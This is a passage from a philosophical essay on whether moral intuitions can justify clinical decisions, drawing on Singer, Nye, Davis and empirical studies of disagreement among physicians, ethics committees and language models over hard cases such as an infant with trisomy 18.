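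Singer anticipates the objection that "five deaths are worse than one" is an intuition too. He answers that it may be a rational intuition, unlike an emotional reaction left over from evolution. He compares it to the axioms Henry Sidgwick used to defend utilitarianism, such as the axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good matters more than anyone else's. Singer admits that it is not easy even to say what it means for a moral judgment to have a rational basis, but he thinks the only alternative to looking for one is moral skepticism.

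Lenman finds it suspiciously convenient to dismiss other people's intuitions as gut reactions and unsupported appeals while treating one's own as axioms "of real clearness and certainty". If Singer means that his axioms survive scrutiny better than the feeling about the footbridge case, he may be right. But then he is comparing intuitions and keeping the one that holds up better, which is what reflective equilibrium recommends.

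Lenman also doubts that evolution separates the two kinds of intuition as neatly as Singer needs. Concern for everyone alike may also have an evolutionary explanation. For instance, if our ancestors seldom met outsiders, undiscriminating kindness would have put them at little disadvantage. An evolutionary explanation also doesn't make a judgment wrong, since evolution may explain why people value many real virtues. And anyone who dismisses the feeling about the footbridge has to hold that the closeness of a killing makes no moral difference. Lenman follows the philosopher Selim Berker in pointing out that this is itself a substantive moral intuition, which brain scans could not provide.

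These replies do not defeat utilitarianism. Singer's intuition might well be more trustworthy than the ones he rejects. He and Lenman also disagree less than it seems, because Singer has no objection to a reflective equilibrium wide enough to let people discard all their ordinary moral beliefs, though he thinks it is then no longer a distinctive method. But the replies do show that Singer still relies on an intuition to end the regress, even if it is a very general one.

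### Nye's directly plausible principles

Howard Nye (2015), in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods*, shares Singer's distrust of verdicts about cases and is more open about what he relies on instead. He calls a principle directly plausible if it seems true when one considers it apart from what follows from it. Nye acknowledges that many philosophers would call this an intuition, and he avoids the word only because people associate it with cases. He thinks moral reasoning should rest on the principles that seem most plausible once their exact meaning is clear. In his view, intuitions about cases may suggest a principle or help people understand it, but a conflict with them is never in itself a reason to reject the principle.

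Nye mainly argues that this exposes prejudice better than comparing cases does. He imagines a slaveholder who is proud of his fine moral perception and whose verdicts consistently depend on race. Showing him more cases will not help much, because race will influence those verdicts too. But if someone asks him what race amounts to, and he has to answer that it is skin color, hair texture and where one's ancestors lived, he may find it hard to believe that such things could matter in themselves. He could then see that his verdicts were the problem.

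The method applies directly to the girl's case. Nye asks whether a person's intellectual ability could in itself make our reasons not to cause her pain stronger or weaker. The idea is hard to believe when put so plainly. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the lord of other people. A doctor who has been taking the girl's pain less seriously because of her expected mental deficits should therefore stop doing so, even if his feelings about particular infants do not change.

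Whether her deficits make a longer life less of a benefit to her is much less obvious, as Nye himself mentions. Some philosophers think that the value of a life depends only on how far enjoyment exceeds misery, while others think it also depends on how sophisticated a person's experiences and activities are. Both views remain somewhat plausible even after careful explanation. The staff would have to judge which is more plausible, so they would still need intuition, but about a pair of principles instead of the girl's case. Many of the principles Nye defends also hold only "all else equal". The principle that "the fact that an act would harm someone is a reason against it" does not determine how much surgical pain a few more months are worth.

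It can also be hard to tell whether a case supports a principle or merely clarifies it. In 1972 Singer argued that people in rich countries should give much more to famine relief, using the example of a man who can save a drowning child by getting his clothes muddy. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) treats the verdict that the man must save the child as support for Singer's general principle about preventing harm. Nye thinks the example only helps readers appreciate how plausible the principle already was.

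Nye applies the same distinction to the principle that nobody has to do more because others have failed to do their share. Suppose two children are drowning. You have saved the nearer one, and a stranger who could easily have saved the other has walked away. Saving the second child would ruin your $200 jacket. The principle implies that you may leave, and Nye says this reveals how petty the principle always was. Someone else could describe the same thought as rejecting a principle because it gives the wrong verdict. Galan Tames (2018) describes intuitions about principles and intuitions about cases as tools that ethicists cannot avoid using, which seems closer to how people, including Nye, actually reason.

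### Whether reasons reduce the need for intuition

Davis's first claim holds under all of these proposals, because a defender of reflective equilibrium, a utilitarian and a follower of Nye each rely on some moral judgment that they do not infer from another.

His second claim is more doubtful. A utilitarian may need an intuition to accept her theory, but she does not then need a new one for each conflict between autonomy and beneficence. She needs estimates of pain and happiness, which are difficult for a different reason. Her moral judgments depend heavily on that one intuition, and most people in bioethics don't share it, but she relies on fewer intuitions than a doctor who balances four principles.

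Reasons can also reduce the need for intuition without a complete theory. The easiest of McDougall and colleagues' comparisons for Ellie was between her chance of parenthood and the risk to her ovaries. Instead of judging which consideration was more important, the team could ask which outcome was more likely. They still had to assume that a chance of having children is worth something, but they had already assumed that.

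In other cases Davis seems right. The doctor who defended her view of the girl's surgery began with a disputed claim about pain and a few months of life. After giving two reasons, she was defending another disputed claim, about suffering without a purpose. She understood her own view better, and her colleague knew where to disagree with her, but she needed intuition as much as before. So Davis's second claim may well hold for the cases that most divide a committee, though it is false as a general claim about giving reasons.

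### Whether reasons constrain intuition

Richard Posner, an American judge who thinks academic moral philosophy is futile, gives some support to Davis's third claim. He writes that every move in a moral argument "can be checked by a countermove". If that is true, a clever enough doctor can keep any intuition she likes. Lenman replies with Posner's own remark that one can always argue both sides of a public policy question, but the arguments for one side may be completely unconvincing. Posner's example, from 1999, was an argument for a minimum wage of $50 an hour. Lenman thinks some moral ideas are equally hopeless, such as the idea that it is wicked to enjoy music of any kind.

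Some reasons fail because they depend on a false belief. Posner concedes that if people throw virgins into volcanoes only to make the crops grow, evidence that this doesn't help the crops should end the practice. Medicine has many such cases. A doctor who would withhold surgery from every infant with trisomy 18 because he believes the condition is always fatal must find another reason when he learns that some of these children reach their teens, and he may discover that he has none.

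The need for consistency also limits what people can go on believing. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that Nye cites, people were more likely to choose a policy for 600 people when they heard that it would save 200 than when they heard that 400 would die. A doctor could make the same mistake about the girl by favoring surgery after hearing of a 10% chance of surviving the year but opposing it after hearing of a 90% chance of dying. Once somebody points out that both figures describe the same odds, the doctor can't keep both reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a hopeful view that "moral consistency reasoning" is well suited to dealing with clashes between people's quick emotional responses and their slower deliberate ones.

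As Nye observes, however, learning that one's reactions depend on the wording shows only that one of them is mistaken, not which one. The doctor can restore consistency by favoring surgery under both descriptions or by opposing it under both. A defender of Davis could therefore say that reasons can rule out combinations of intuitions but not any single intuition. He could add that in most disputes the inconsistency is less plain than in the example of 10% and 90%. Before anyone can accuse the doctor of treating two infants inconsistently, they have to agree that the infants are alike in the ways that matter, which is the same juncture the casuist faces.

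This defense is reasonable, but a person still has strong grounds to abandon an intuition if every way of keeping it requires her to give up several others that she holds more firmly, even though logic alone does not compel her. Lenman's example is Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make the trolley problem famous. In 2008, after years of failing to find a satisfactory rationale for the usual verdicts, she revised her belief about turning the trolley.

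Thomson may not be typical. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose work Singer draws on, thinks that everyday moral reasoning mostly rationalizes what people already feel. Few of the Norwegian clinicians who consulted an ethics committee said that the meeting had changed their opinion. If Davis means that stated reasons seldom move people, that may be true. But a constraint still applies to people who ignore it. A doctor may be told that she counted the girl's pain for less because the girl is disabled. If she has no answer but keeps her verdict, she has lost her justification for it, even if she doesn't notice.

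"Does not constrain" is therefore too strong as a claim about justification. Reasons can undermine a doctor's verdict if the doctor discounts the girl's pain or mistakenly thinks that no child with her condition survives infancy. But they do not settle a disagreement between two doctors who have the facts right, count her pain fully, and treat similar infants alike, but differ on whether a few months with her parents would be worth the operation.

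## How far decision-makers agree when judgment is needed

Researchers have usually studied how often people disagree about what to do for a patient by giving many people the same written case and comparing their answers.

### Fifty cases designed to be difficult

The most detailed figures come from VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 dilemmas that Payal Chandak and colleagues built for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is still on a ventilator two days later and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disabilities, but it is too early to know how severe. Her parents want every treatment continued. The physician must either insert a new line and continue intensive care, or remove the breathing tube today and keep her comfortable.

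Each option is labeled as promoting, violating or being neutral toward each of the four principles, so the labels record what people think a principle implies in a particular case. One physician might say that removing the baby's tube violates beneficence because it gives up her chance of living. Another might call it neutral because he doubts that such a life would benefit her.

Eight physicians relabeled the cases without seeing the original labels or one another's. Three physicians labeled each of seven cases, and two labeled each of the rest. On average, a pair of physicians gave the same label 59% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since there are only three labels. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from random labeling, then subtracting the result from 1. A score of 1 means perfect agreement,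 and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version used here also treats "promotes" against "violates" as a larger disagreement than either against "neutral". The physicians scored 0.527, so they disagreed a little less than half as much as chance would predict.

Of the physicians' disagreements, 83% were between "neutral" and one of the other labels. The other 17%, or roughly 7% of all comparisons, were between "promotes" and "violates". The physicians often disagreed about whether a principle was relevant to an option, but they seldom read it in opposite ways. This is a milder problem than Clouser and Gert's criticism of the principles suggests. These figures may underestimate disagreement, however, because all eight physicians had helped to write or approve the cases.

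Small differences in labeling can greatly change the results calculated from the labels. The physicians' labels replaced only 38 of the original 400, but when Chandak and colleagues re-estimated the priorities of 12 language models with the new set, the top principle changed for half of the models.

A separate panel of 25 American physicians chose between the two options in every case. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes, so at least eight physicians took the less popular side. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of overall agreement, was 0.244. Kappa is the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, divided by the most it could exceed chance, so it also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement. If physicians choose the two options about equally often, two of them will agree by chance half the time, and a kappa of 0.244 means that they agreed about 62%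 of the time.

These choices are weaker evidence of how people weigh principles than they seem. Two physicians who choose differently for the premature baby may weigh her parents' wishes differently, but they may also disagree about what would benefit her or imagine "severe" disability differently. The panel was also a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centers, and each member took part for about an hour without pay.

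The figures don't measure how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice, because the cases were chosen to be hard. The instructions for writing them required a balanced conflict with no widely accepted answer. Physicians then reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, some because the patient's capacity to decide, or a relative's authority to speak for her, already settled the matter. Surprisingly, at least 18 of the 25 physicians still agreed in 26 of the 50 remaining cases.

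### Consistent answers from language models

The language models were much more consistent. Each of the 12 models answered every case ten times in January 2026, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. It was just as consistent when the physicians were divided. In another test of three models, rewording a case seldom changed the recommendation, but reversing a morally important detail, such as which treatment the patient wanted, changed it more often.

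So the models were responding to the content of the cases, but their consistency does not show that they were right. A doctor who recommended surgery to every patient would be perfectly consistent. The model figures also compare ten answers from one model, whereas the panel's figures compare single answers from 25 physicians. Each physician might have been just as consistent if asked again.

In a July 2026 rerun, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was consistent in 46 of the 50 cases, but its usual recommendation differed from that of the older GPT-5.2 in six. If those six cases have correct answers, one of the two models usually gave the wrong answer in each. Chandak and colleagues worry about what happens when many patients rely on a single model. A patient who doubts her physician's advice may well hear a different view from a second physician, but if she asks the same model again, she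 will probably get the same recommendation.

### Weights that did not predict judgments

If people disagree because they give the principles different weights, measuring those weights should make it possible to predict the disagreement. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tried this with 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland. She added confidentiality and truth-telling to the usual four principles. The students compared all fifteen pairs of the six and rated how strongly they preferred one to the other. Page then used the analytic hierarchy process to turn each student's answers into a set of weights.

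The students gave nonmaleficence an average weight of 0.25 and the other principles between 0.12 and 0.16. Some students' weights differed greatly from these averages. One student gave nonmaleficence 0.48, while another gave it 0.07 and gave confidentiality 0.47.

The students also read four scenarios, including one about a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses and one about a patient who wanted to end his life. They rated how ethical the action described was and whether they would do the same. Their weights did not predict either rating, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. For example, the correlation between the weight students gave autonomy and their sympathy for the patient who wanted to die was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

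Page considers several explanations. The scenarios may not have set the principles clearly against each other, though she doubts this because bioethicists often use the transfusion case for that purpose. The details of a scenario may have changed how much each principle mattered to the students. Or the principles may influence people indirectly, by shaping more specific norms about what they should do. She thinks the main problem is that nobody has a good account of how people use principles to make decisions.

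The second explanation is what a follower of Ross would expect. A student can think nonmaleficence usually matters most but judge that it matters little in a particular case because the harm is small. Page reports a similar pattern in an earlier study by Ruth Landau and Rivka Osmo, in which Israeli social workers gave their principles different importance from case to case. If people generally do this, the results count against giving each principle a fixed weight in advance, but not against balancing.

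However, the study is too weak to establish even that. The students rated a single action in each scenario and never had to choose between two. Many of their comparisons also contradicted one another, as when someone prefers justice to autonomy, autonomy to truth-telling, and truth-telling to justice. On an index where 0 is perfectly consistent and 1 is random, they averaged 0.32, and the recommended limit is 0.10. Removing the most inconsistent students left the average weights unchanged, but predicting a student's judgments requires her own weights, and those may have been largely noise. The study also had only 94 students, so it could have missed a weak relationship, and none of them had to make such decisions for a living.

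### Intensive care staff, consultants and committees

People who do make such decisions also disagree. *Determinants in Canadian health care workers of the decision to withdraw life support* (Cook, Guyatt and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 1,361 doctors and nurses from intensive care units in 37 Canadian hospitals. Each read two of 12 scenarios and chose one of five levels of care, from comfort measures to full intensive care. A majority chose the same level in only one scenario. In eight of the 12, more than 10% chose each extreme.

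Some staff would have done everything for a patient whom others would only have kept comfortable. The number of options cannot explain a disagreement that large, although a majority is harder to reach with five levels of care than with two, and neighboring levels may differ little in practice. Yet the same staff largely agreed about which considerations were important, chiefly the patient's chances of surviving, mental abilities before the illness, and age. This is the pattern one would expect if hospital procedures help people list what matters and then leave them to weigh it.

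Their choices also varied with the city they worked in, the size of their unit and how long ago they had graduated. Some of this variation may be defensible, since a small unit may be unable to offer what a large one can. Differences that come from the doctor's own background are harder to defend. *Physician Characteristics Associated with Decisions to Withdraw Life Support* (Christakis and Asch, 1995) described four comatose patients. In every case, withdrawal fitted both the patient's previously stated goals and the family's current wishes. Even so, Catholic and Jewish physicians were less willing than others to withdraw life support.

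People who specialize in ethics also disagree about cases. In the early 1990s, 154 people at a meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, most of them ethics consultants or members of ethics committees, considered seven versions of a case about a patient in a persistent vegetative state (awake but showing no awareness). They generally agreed on only one version, in which the patient's advance directive and family both called for stopping treatment, and 93% recommended stopping all of it. Nobody followed the directive in every version, and the participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they would want such treatment themselves.

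When every ethics committee in Norway received the same written case about a dying patient, they reached different conclusions, even though committees can discuss a case before they answer. All stressed good communication with the family, but they interpreted the medical facts differently and disagreed about how the patient might be suffering, and some did not know the law well enough.

A Japanese comparison is more encouraging. *A multi-facility comparative study of agreement contents on ethical issues* (Shimizu, Higa and colleagues, 2024) compared what teams at 12 hospitals with experience of ethics consultation agreed on after discussing two simulated cases. The teams differed in the details, but many emphasized building a relationship with the patient and family, finding out or inferring what the patient wanted, and then discussing the best course. They leaned toward preserving life and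 its quality while the patient's wishes remained unclear. Much of this agreement is about how to decide, though, and the Norwegian committees also agreed about communication. Two teams could both try to discover a patient's wishes and then treat the patient differently.

In real consultations, the people involved usually reach agreement. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* reports that 21 of 27 consultations ended in a recommendation that all the parties supported. Such agreement matters to the patient and to the staff who have to carry out the plan. But some members may have given way because they were tired rather than because they were persuaded, and a different group might have agreed just as amicably on the opposite plan. The Norwegian committees show that conclusions can vary a lot between meetings even when the people within each meeting agree.

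### Comparing cases in a different order

None of these studies asked people which settled case a new one most resembled, so they don't directly test how far casuists agree on that judgment. They offer some indirect support for the idea of a paradigm case, though. The 93% agreement about the vegetative patient is close to what a casuist means by a settled verdict, and it came in the version where all the considerations favored the same decision. The members of the National Commission likewise found it easier to agree about cases than about principles. But people who agree on a paradigm can still disagree about whether a new case resembles it.

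Experiments on philosophers come closer to this question because they examine how someone judges one case after another. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of well-known moral puzzles in different orders. One pair was the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Another compared a drunk driver who harms no one with one who kills somebody, and another compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own.

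The order of the cases affected all the groups to a similar degree. People were more likely to judge the switch and the footbridge morally equivalent if they read about the footbridge first. The order mainly changed their judgment of the switch, the less disturbing case. Presumably, people who have just condemned pushing a stranger are warier of throwing the switch.

The effect of case order should concern a casuist, whose method depends on judging how alike two cases are. If order influences doctors as it influenced the philosophers, a committee's view of how closely the girl with trisomy 18 resembles Strong's infant with anencephaly might depend on whether it discussed that infant before or after the one with Klinefelter's syndrome. The experiments used trolley problems rather than patients, so we can't infer from them which order would make the two cases seem more alike, but a committee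 could discuss the cases in both orders and see whether its view changes.

The order of the puzzles also affected which general principles the philosophers said they accepted afterwards. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. A philosopher may therefore believe that she is applying a principle she has always held, when her confidence in it partly reflects which case she read first.

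### Whether expertise or reflection helps

The philosophers may have answered carelessly, or few of them may have specialized in these puzzles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman addressed both possibilities in a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case.

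Besides trolley problems, the participants faced a choice modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. They could save some of the people threatened by a disease for certain, or take a gamble that might save them all. As in the original experiment, the wording mentioned either how many people would be saved or how many would die.

Order and wording both had substantial effects on the philosophers, no smaller than on the other academics. The forced delay did not reduce these effects. They were also no smaller among participants who already knew the puzzles, said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or considered themselves experts on the issues. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

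Expertise in other fields does not reliably help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which the wording of the disease problem swayed intelligence analysts more than college students. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich tested whether it matters if people imagine performing an action themselves or watching somebody else perform it. This affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people, but in the opposite direction. Hospital roles differ in the same way, since the surgeon operates and the ethicist only advises.

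The experiments undermine the assumption that training in ethics, by itself, makes somebody's intuitions about cases steadier than a nurse's or a parent's, but the results have limits. Fifteen seconds is a short time to reflect, whereas an ethics committee may spend an hour on a patient its members have met. The average answer can also shift even if many people would give the same answer in either order. And philosophers may be better at other things that a consultation requires. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention evidence that philosophy graduate students are unusually good at evaluating arguments.

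### What disagreement can show

When two people disagree about a patient, at least one of them may be judging unreliably. The clearest sign of unreliability is a judgment that changes with something everyone agrees is irrelevant, such as the order in which the cases are presented. Disagreement between doctors in different cities is weaker evidence of unreliability, because their hospitals may offer different treatments.

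People may also be relying on different beliefs about the facts. In *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008) gave two American and two Japanese experts the case of Mrs. Sakata, a 92-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who can no longer swallow and keeps pulling out her feeding tube. Her doctor recommends a tube through the wall of her stomach. The daughter-in-law who has cared for her wants no further invasive treatment, while a grandson abroad would accept the tube. The American experts recommended comfort care only and wanted the staff to contact the grandson. The Japanese experts recommended fluids through a drip and a nutrition team to help her eat by mouth, and were content to let the daughter-in-law decide.

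Much of this disagreement was about medicine. The Americans thought Mrs. Sakata was near the end of her life, and cited evidence that artificial feeding does not prolong life in late Alzheimer's disease. The Japanese physician thought a patient like her might live two or three more years with nutrition. Better evidence about survival could bring them closer. It would not settle everything, because the American physician thought that keeping a severely demented person alive by tube was pointless, and the Japanese physician thought it socially important to keep a patient alive as long as her family wished. (With only two experts from each country, the study cannot show that Americans and Japanese in general differ in this way.)

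People who agree about the facts can still disagree because they use different definitions. Kusterbeck, a writer on medical ethics, reports that ethicists often cite two professional statements that define "potentially inappropriate treatment" differently. An ethicist can use one to support withdrawing a patient's treatment, while a colleague can use the other to support continuing it.

Finally, people may have different values without any of them being mistaken. *Spanning our differences* (Antiel, Humeniuk and Tilburt, 2014) surveyed 1,032 American physicians about helping a terminally ill patient to hasten her death. A third had no moral objection, a third had a moderate one and a third a strong one. The physicians also completed a questionnaire based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that people's moral intuitions have several foundations, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.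 Physicians on both sides rated care and fairness highly. They differed most over sanctity, which those with strong objections rated 1.2 points higher on a six-point scale.

Antiel and colleagues suggest that the four principles mainly express care and fairness, which would explain why almost everyone accepts them and why they do so little to settle disputes about the sanctity of life. But their survey does not show that differences over sanctity cause the disagreement, because a physician who rates sanctity highly and objects to hastening death may be expressing the same conviction twice. Finding the source of a disagreement also does not show that both sides are reasonable, since a doctor's values may differ from his colleagues' because he is prejudiced.

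*Ethical challenges and moral conflicts in periviability prenatal counseling*, a review of how professionals advise parents who may have an extremely premature baby, makes a better case for tolerating some variation. Staff in the same hospital often have different priorities, such as the baby's prognosis, the mother's health or the avoidance of suffering, so parents sometimes receive conflicting messages. The review attributes some of this to failures of training and organization. But it also suggests that when the outcome is so uncertain, the right goals for the conversation may depend on what each family cares about. If so, differences in the advice given to different families are not evidence of error, though conflicting advice to the same parents might be.

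A hospital can take steps to find out which kind of disagreement it has. The two doctors who disagree about the girl with trisomy 18 could first write down how likely they think she is to survive the operations and how much pain they expect her to have. If their estimates differ, they can look for better evidence. If the estimates match, the doctors could discuss the infants with Klinefelter's syndrome and anencephaly in the opposite order, then reconsider the girl's case with her chances stated both as survival and as death. A doctor whose verdict changes has learned that it was less firm than she thought. If both verdicts stay the same, the doctors probably differ about how much a short life with her family is worth to the girl, and they can't find out which of them is right by surveying their colleagues.

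## Whether intuitions can justify a clinical decision

If the two doctors still disagree about the girl with trisomy 18 after checking their facts, each is relying on an intuition. Whether either has a good basis for a decision depends on how an intuition could justify anything.

### How an intuition could justify a belief

Ross appealed to self-evidence. On Robert Audi's account, a truth is self-evident if properly understanding it is enough to justify believing it. One of Audi's moral examples, as Bedke reports, is that if burning a person with a red-hot poker would cause him excruciating pain, that is a moral reason not to do it. Someone who asks for proof of this has probably not understood what pain or a reason is.

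Verdicts about patients are unlikely to be self-evident. Bedke borrows an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that encouraging children to smoke is obviously wrong, but someone who had never heard that smoking causes disease could understand that claim perfectly and still not be justified in believing it. The claim that the girl's parents may refuse surgery depends on many more facts, and on how to resolve a conflict of duties, which Ross left to judgment. So self-evidence might justify the staff in believing that the girl's pain counts against the operation, but not that it matters more than a few months at home.

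Many contemporary intuitionists compare intuition with perception and memory. If you seem to remember locking your car, you are justified in believing that you did unless you have some reason to doubt it. Michael Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism treats moral intuitions the same way. If something seems true to you and you believe it for that reason, you have some justification for believing it, though you may lose that justification when you learn more. This applies to verdicts about patients as well as to principles, so if an operation seems wrong to one doctor and right to another, both start with some justification.

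The principle justifies a great many beliefs because it requires no connection between how things seem and how they are. It would justify even the beliefs of people whom an evil demon was systematically deceiving. It also gives some justification to a doctor who has never examined his belief that severely disabled people have little to live for. Some philosophers therefore require that the belief come from a reliable process. That seems sensible, but we can check a moral intuition only by using other moral judgments, not by an independent test like trying a car door to see whether it is locked.

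On a coherence account, the justification comes from those other judgments. DeGrazia thinks the most powerful arguments in ethics rarely appeal to a theory and instead start from a sturdy norm, usually one far more specific. He believes this way of arguing fits the coherence model. In the girl's case, a sturdy norm might be that a child's disability doesn't make her pain matter less. A doctor whose verdict fits this norm, the medical facts and her own views about other infants has more justification than one who has only a strong feeling. But as *The independence of medical ethics* points out, a judgment may survive reflection without being enlightened, because people are good at reasoning toward what they want to believe.

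The last two accounts are compatible. An intuition about a patient could give a doctor a little initial justification, which she can strengthen by finding that the intuition fits her other beliefs or lose by discovering that something distorted it.

### Disagreement and distortion

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks people should distrust their moral intuitions until they have confirmed them. He compares relying on an intuition that others do not share to picking a thermometer at random from a box of a hundred when you know some are unreliable. Physicians often disagree about hard cases, so if those cases have correct answers, many physicians' intuitions about them must be wrong.

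Bedke thinks this comparison overstates the problem. You do not always have to stop trusting your eyes when someone reports seeing something different. Some intuitionists go further and suggest that a person who lacks your intuition may show by this that she is not your equal as a judge. That idea would be dangerous in a hospital, because a surgeon could use it to dismiss the judgment of any nurse who disagreed with him.

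A better reply is that many moral disagreements are partly about facts, as the one over Mrs. Sakata's feeding tube was. If the girl's doctors disagree because they expect different amounts of pain, neither has to distrust her moral judgment yet. But if they agree about the facts and have thought equally carefully, each should become less confident, because she cannot reasonably prefer an intuition just because it is hers.

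Sinnott-Armstrong also lists influences that distort moral views, including self-interest, strong emotion, the wording of a case, and the interests of the rich and powerful. He argues that anyone who knows about these influences must check for them, and that her belief then depends on an inference from the results. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow argue instead that a person who rules out the distortions has removed a reason for doubt, and that her intuition can then justify her belief without that inference, as it did before. The difference hardly matters to a clinician, who has to do the same checking either way.

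The experiments on wording and order give more reason to doubt some intuitions than others. As Bedke notes, they mostly tested verdicts about what to do, while Ross claimed self-evidence only for principles about what counts for or against an act. The experiments therefore give little reason to doubt that the girl's pain counts against surgery, but some reason to doubt a judgment that it outweighs all the reasons for surgery, which is the judgment her doctors need.

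### Whose intuitions count

Jaggar and Tobin (2024) argue in *Can Intuitions Justify Moral Claims?* that philosophers' methods for choosing which intuitions to trust work badly when some people have much more power than others. Philosophers trust what seems self-evident to them, test principles against invented cases, or rely on their own expertise. Jaggar and Tobin quote John Maynard Keynes's description of the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who would greet an opponent's remark with a gasp of incredulity and a wagging head, so that "no reply was possible". The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out that Moore formed his views about what is good among a few privileged friends, without asking the servants. She thinks that the more power people have, the more they tend to confuse what they want with what is right.

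A senior surgeon's certainty can similarly end a meeting. Jaggar and Tobin also cite research showing that health care providers routinely discount women's reports of pain. If a committee relies on those providers' sense of how much pain a treatment is worth, it may underestimate the burden on female patients without anybody noticing.

Jaggar and Tobin would keep intuitions, because they think morality could not begin without them and that people with little power sometimes notice an injustice that others miss. For example, White abolitionists recognized the physical cruelty of slavery, but Black abolitionists had to show how it deprived people of dignity, honor and autonomy. Jaggar and Tobin regard intuitions as starting points that become reliable evidence only after people refine them through democratic discussion. In that discussion, everyone affected by a decision should have a fair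 chance to speak and be understood, and some people may deserve extra credence because their position lets them know more.

In the girl's case, this would mean hearing from her parents, the nurses who would care for her, and perhaps families raising children with trisomy 18. She can't take part, so the others would have to judge who understands her interests best. An adult with a severe disability might notice assumptions about dependence that everyone else shares, but he might know little about dying in infancy.

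Jaggar and Tobin can accept that they rely on intuitions themselves, such as the intuition that everyone affected deserves a hearing, because they never proposed to do without intuitions. Their claim that intuitions are reliable evidence only after democratic discussion is harder to accept. A nurse who sees a colleague slap a confused patient has excellent grounds for thinking it wrong before anybody discusses it. The requirement makes more sense for disputed judgments, especially when those who will bear the consequences have had no say. Even then, as Jaggar and Tobin acknowledge, wide agreement on an intuition does not show that it is true.

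### Davis's account of hard cases

J. K. Davis argued in his 2007 paper that giving reasons does not remove the need for intuition, but he did not think this left clinical decisions unjustified. His positive account has four steps:

1. People can have justified intuitions about easy cases. Nobody needs a theory to know that surgeons should repair the blocked esophagus of an otherwise healthy infant.
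2. A hard case would become easy under ideal conditions, and a person's intuition about it would then be justified too.
3. Nobody works under ideal conditions, but a decision procedure can serve as a heuristic, a practical aid for reaching a judgment close to the intuition one would have under them.
4. A verdict reached in this way can therefore have some justification, even though the person relied on intuition at the junctures. Stated reasons make the heuristic more accurate without replacing intuition.

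A clinician can check an intuition about a case by examining the details more closely, looking for bias and asking colleagues what they think. These checks don't replace intuition, but they give the clinician more reason to trust the resulting judgment.

*Philosophical Intuitions and the Need for an Explanation* similarly distinguishes surface intuitions from robust ones. Surface intuitions are first reactions, perhaps little better than guesses. Robust intuitions reflect competence, careful thought and an effort to avoid common errors, though perhaps nobody ever has a fully robust one. According to Davis, a good procedure moves people toward more robust intuitions.

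A procedure can be useful even if its rules never produce a verdict. Doctors who use the four-topics method have to ask whether a patient like Dax Cowart can decide for himself, and knowing the answer helps them judge.

### What would make the girl's case easy

Davis's account implies that the staff should ask what stands between them and an easy case.

| What makes the case hard | What ideal conditions would provide | What the staff can do now |
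|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how long she would live after surgery on her heart and esophagus | Accurate knowledge of her prospects with and without treatment | Scan her heart and use figures from hospitals that treat such infants |
| Nobody knows how much she would suffer | Knowledge of her pain from day to day | Ask nurses who have cared for similar infants |
| Nobody knows what her life would be like for her | Knowledge of what she would feel and whom she would recognize | Talk to families of older children with trisomy 18 |
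| The parents' reasons may be unclear | A full understanding of their refusal | Ask whether it reflects her interests, exhaustion or wrong information |
| The staff may be prejudiced, tired or hurried | Impartial judges with enough time | Get some sleep, discuss the cases in another order and invite someone to argue the other side |
| It is unclear how much a few months at home matter compared with pain | A clear and correct view of their importance | Think further and compare other cases |

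The first five obstacles are real, and removing them might make the decision easy, depending on what the staff learned. Nearly everyone would want to operate if they knew that the girl would live for two years, mostly in comfort and plainly happy with her parents, and nearly everyone would spare her the operation if they knew that she would die on a ventilator a week later. But if she would live for eight months, partly in pain and partly at home, the staff might know everything about those months and still not find the decision easy.

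The last row also differs in kind. Ideal conditions can't simply include having the right values, because Davis's account would then amount to advising people to judge as a correct judge would. Nor can a case count as easy just because somebody feels no doubt. Prejudice made many cases seem easy to Howard Nye's slaveholder. Davis could exclude prejudice from the ideal conditions, but would then need moral judgment to identify it. That is acceptable where the prejudice is plain, as with skin color, but helps less when two doctors each suspect the other of undervaluing or overvaluing a very short life.

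### Approximating a judgment nobody has made

Nobody has judged the girl's case under ideal conditions, so the staff cannot compare their verdict with the ideal one. A hospital could test a procedure indirectly by giving a committee an old case with only the facts available on the first day, then comparing the committee's verdict with what nearly everyone thinks now that the later facts are known. This test would be useful, but only for cases that later facts made easy. A procedure could do well on all of them and still mislead people about the eight-month case.

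Removing known errors doesn't guarantee a closer approximation either. Suppose a doctor overestimates both the pain of surgery and the chance that it will work, and the two mistakes roughly cancel out. Correcting only the second would move her verdict further from the ideal one. Correcting the errors one can find is still sensible, since people can seldom know that two mistakes cancel. But no one can demonstrate that the corrected verdict approximates the ideal one.

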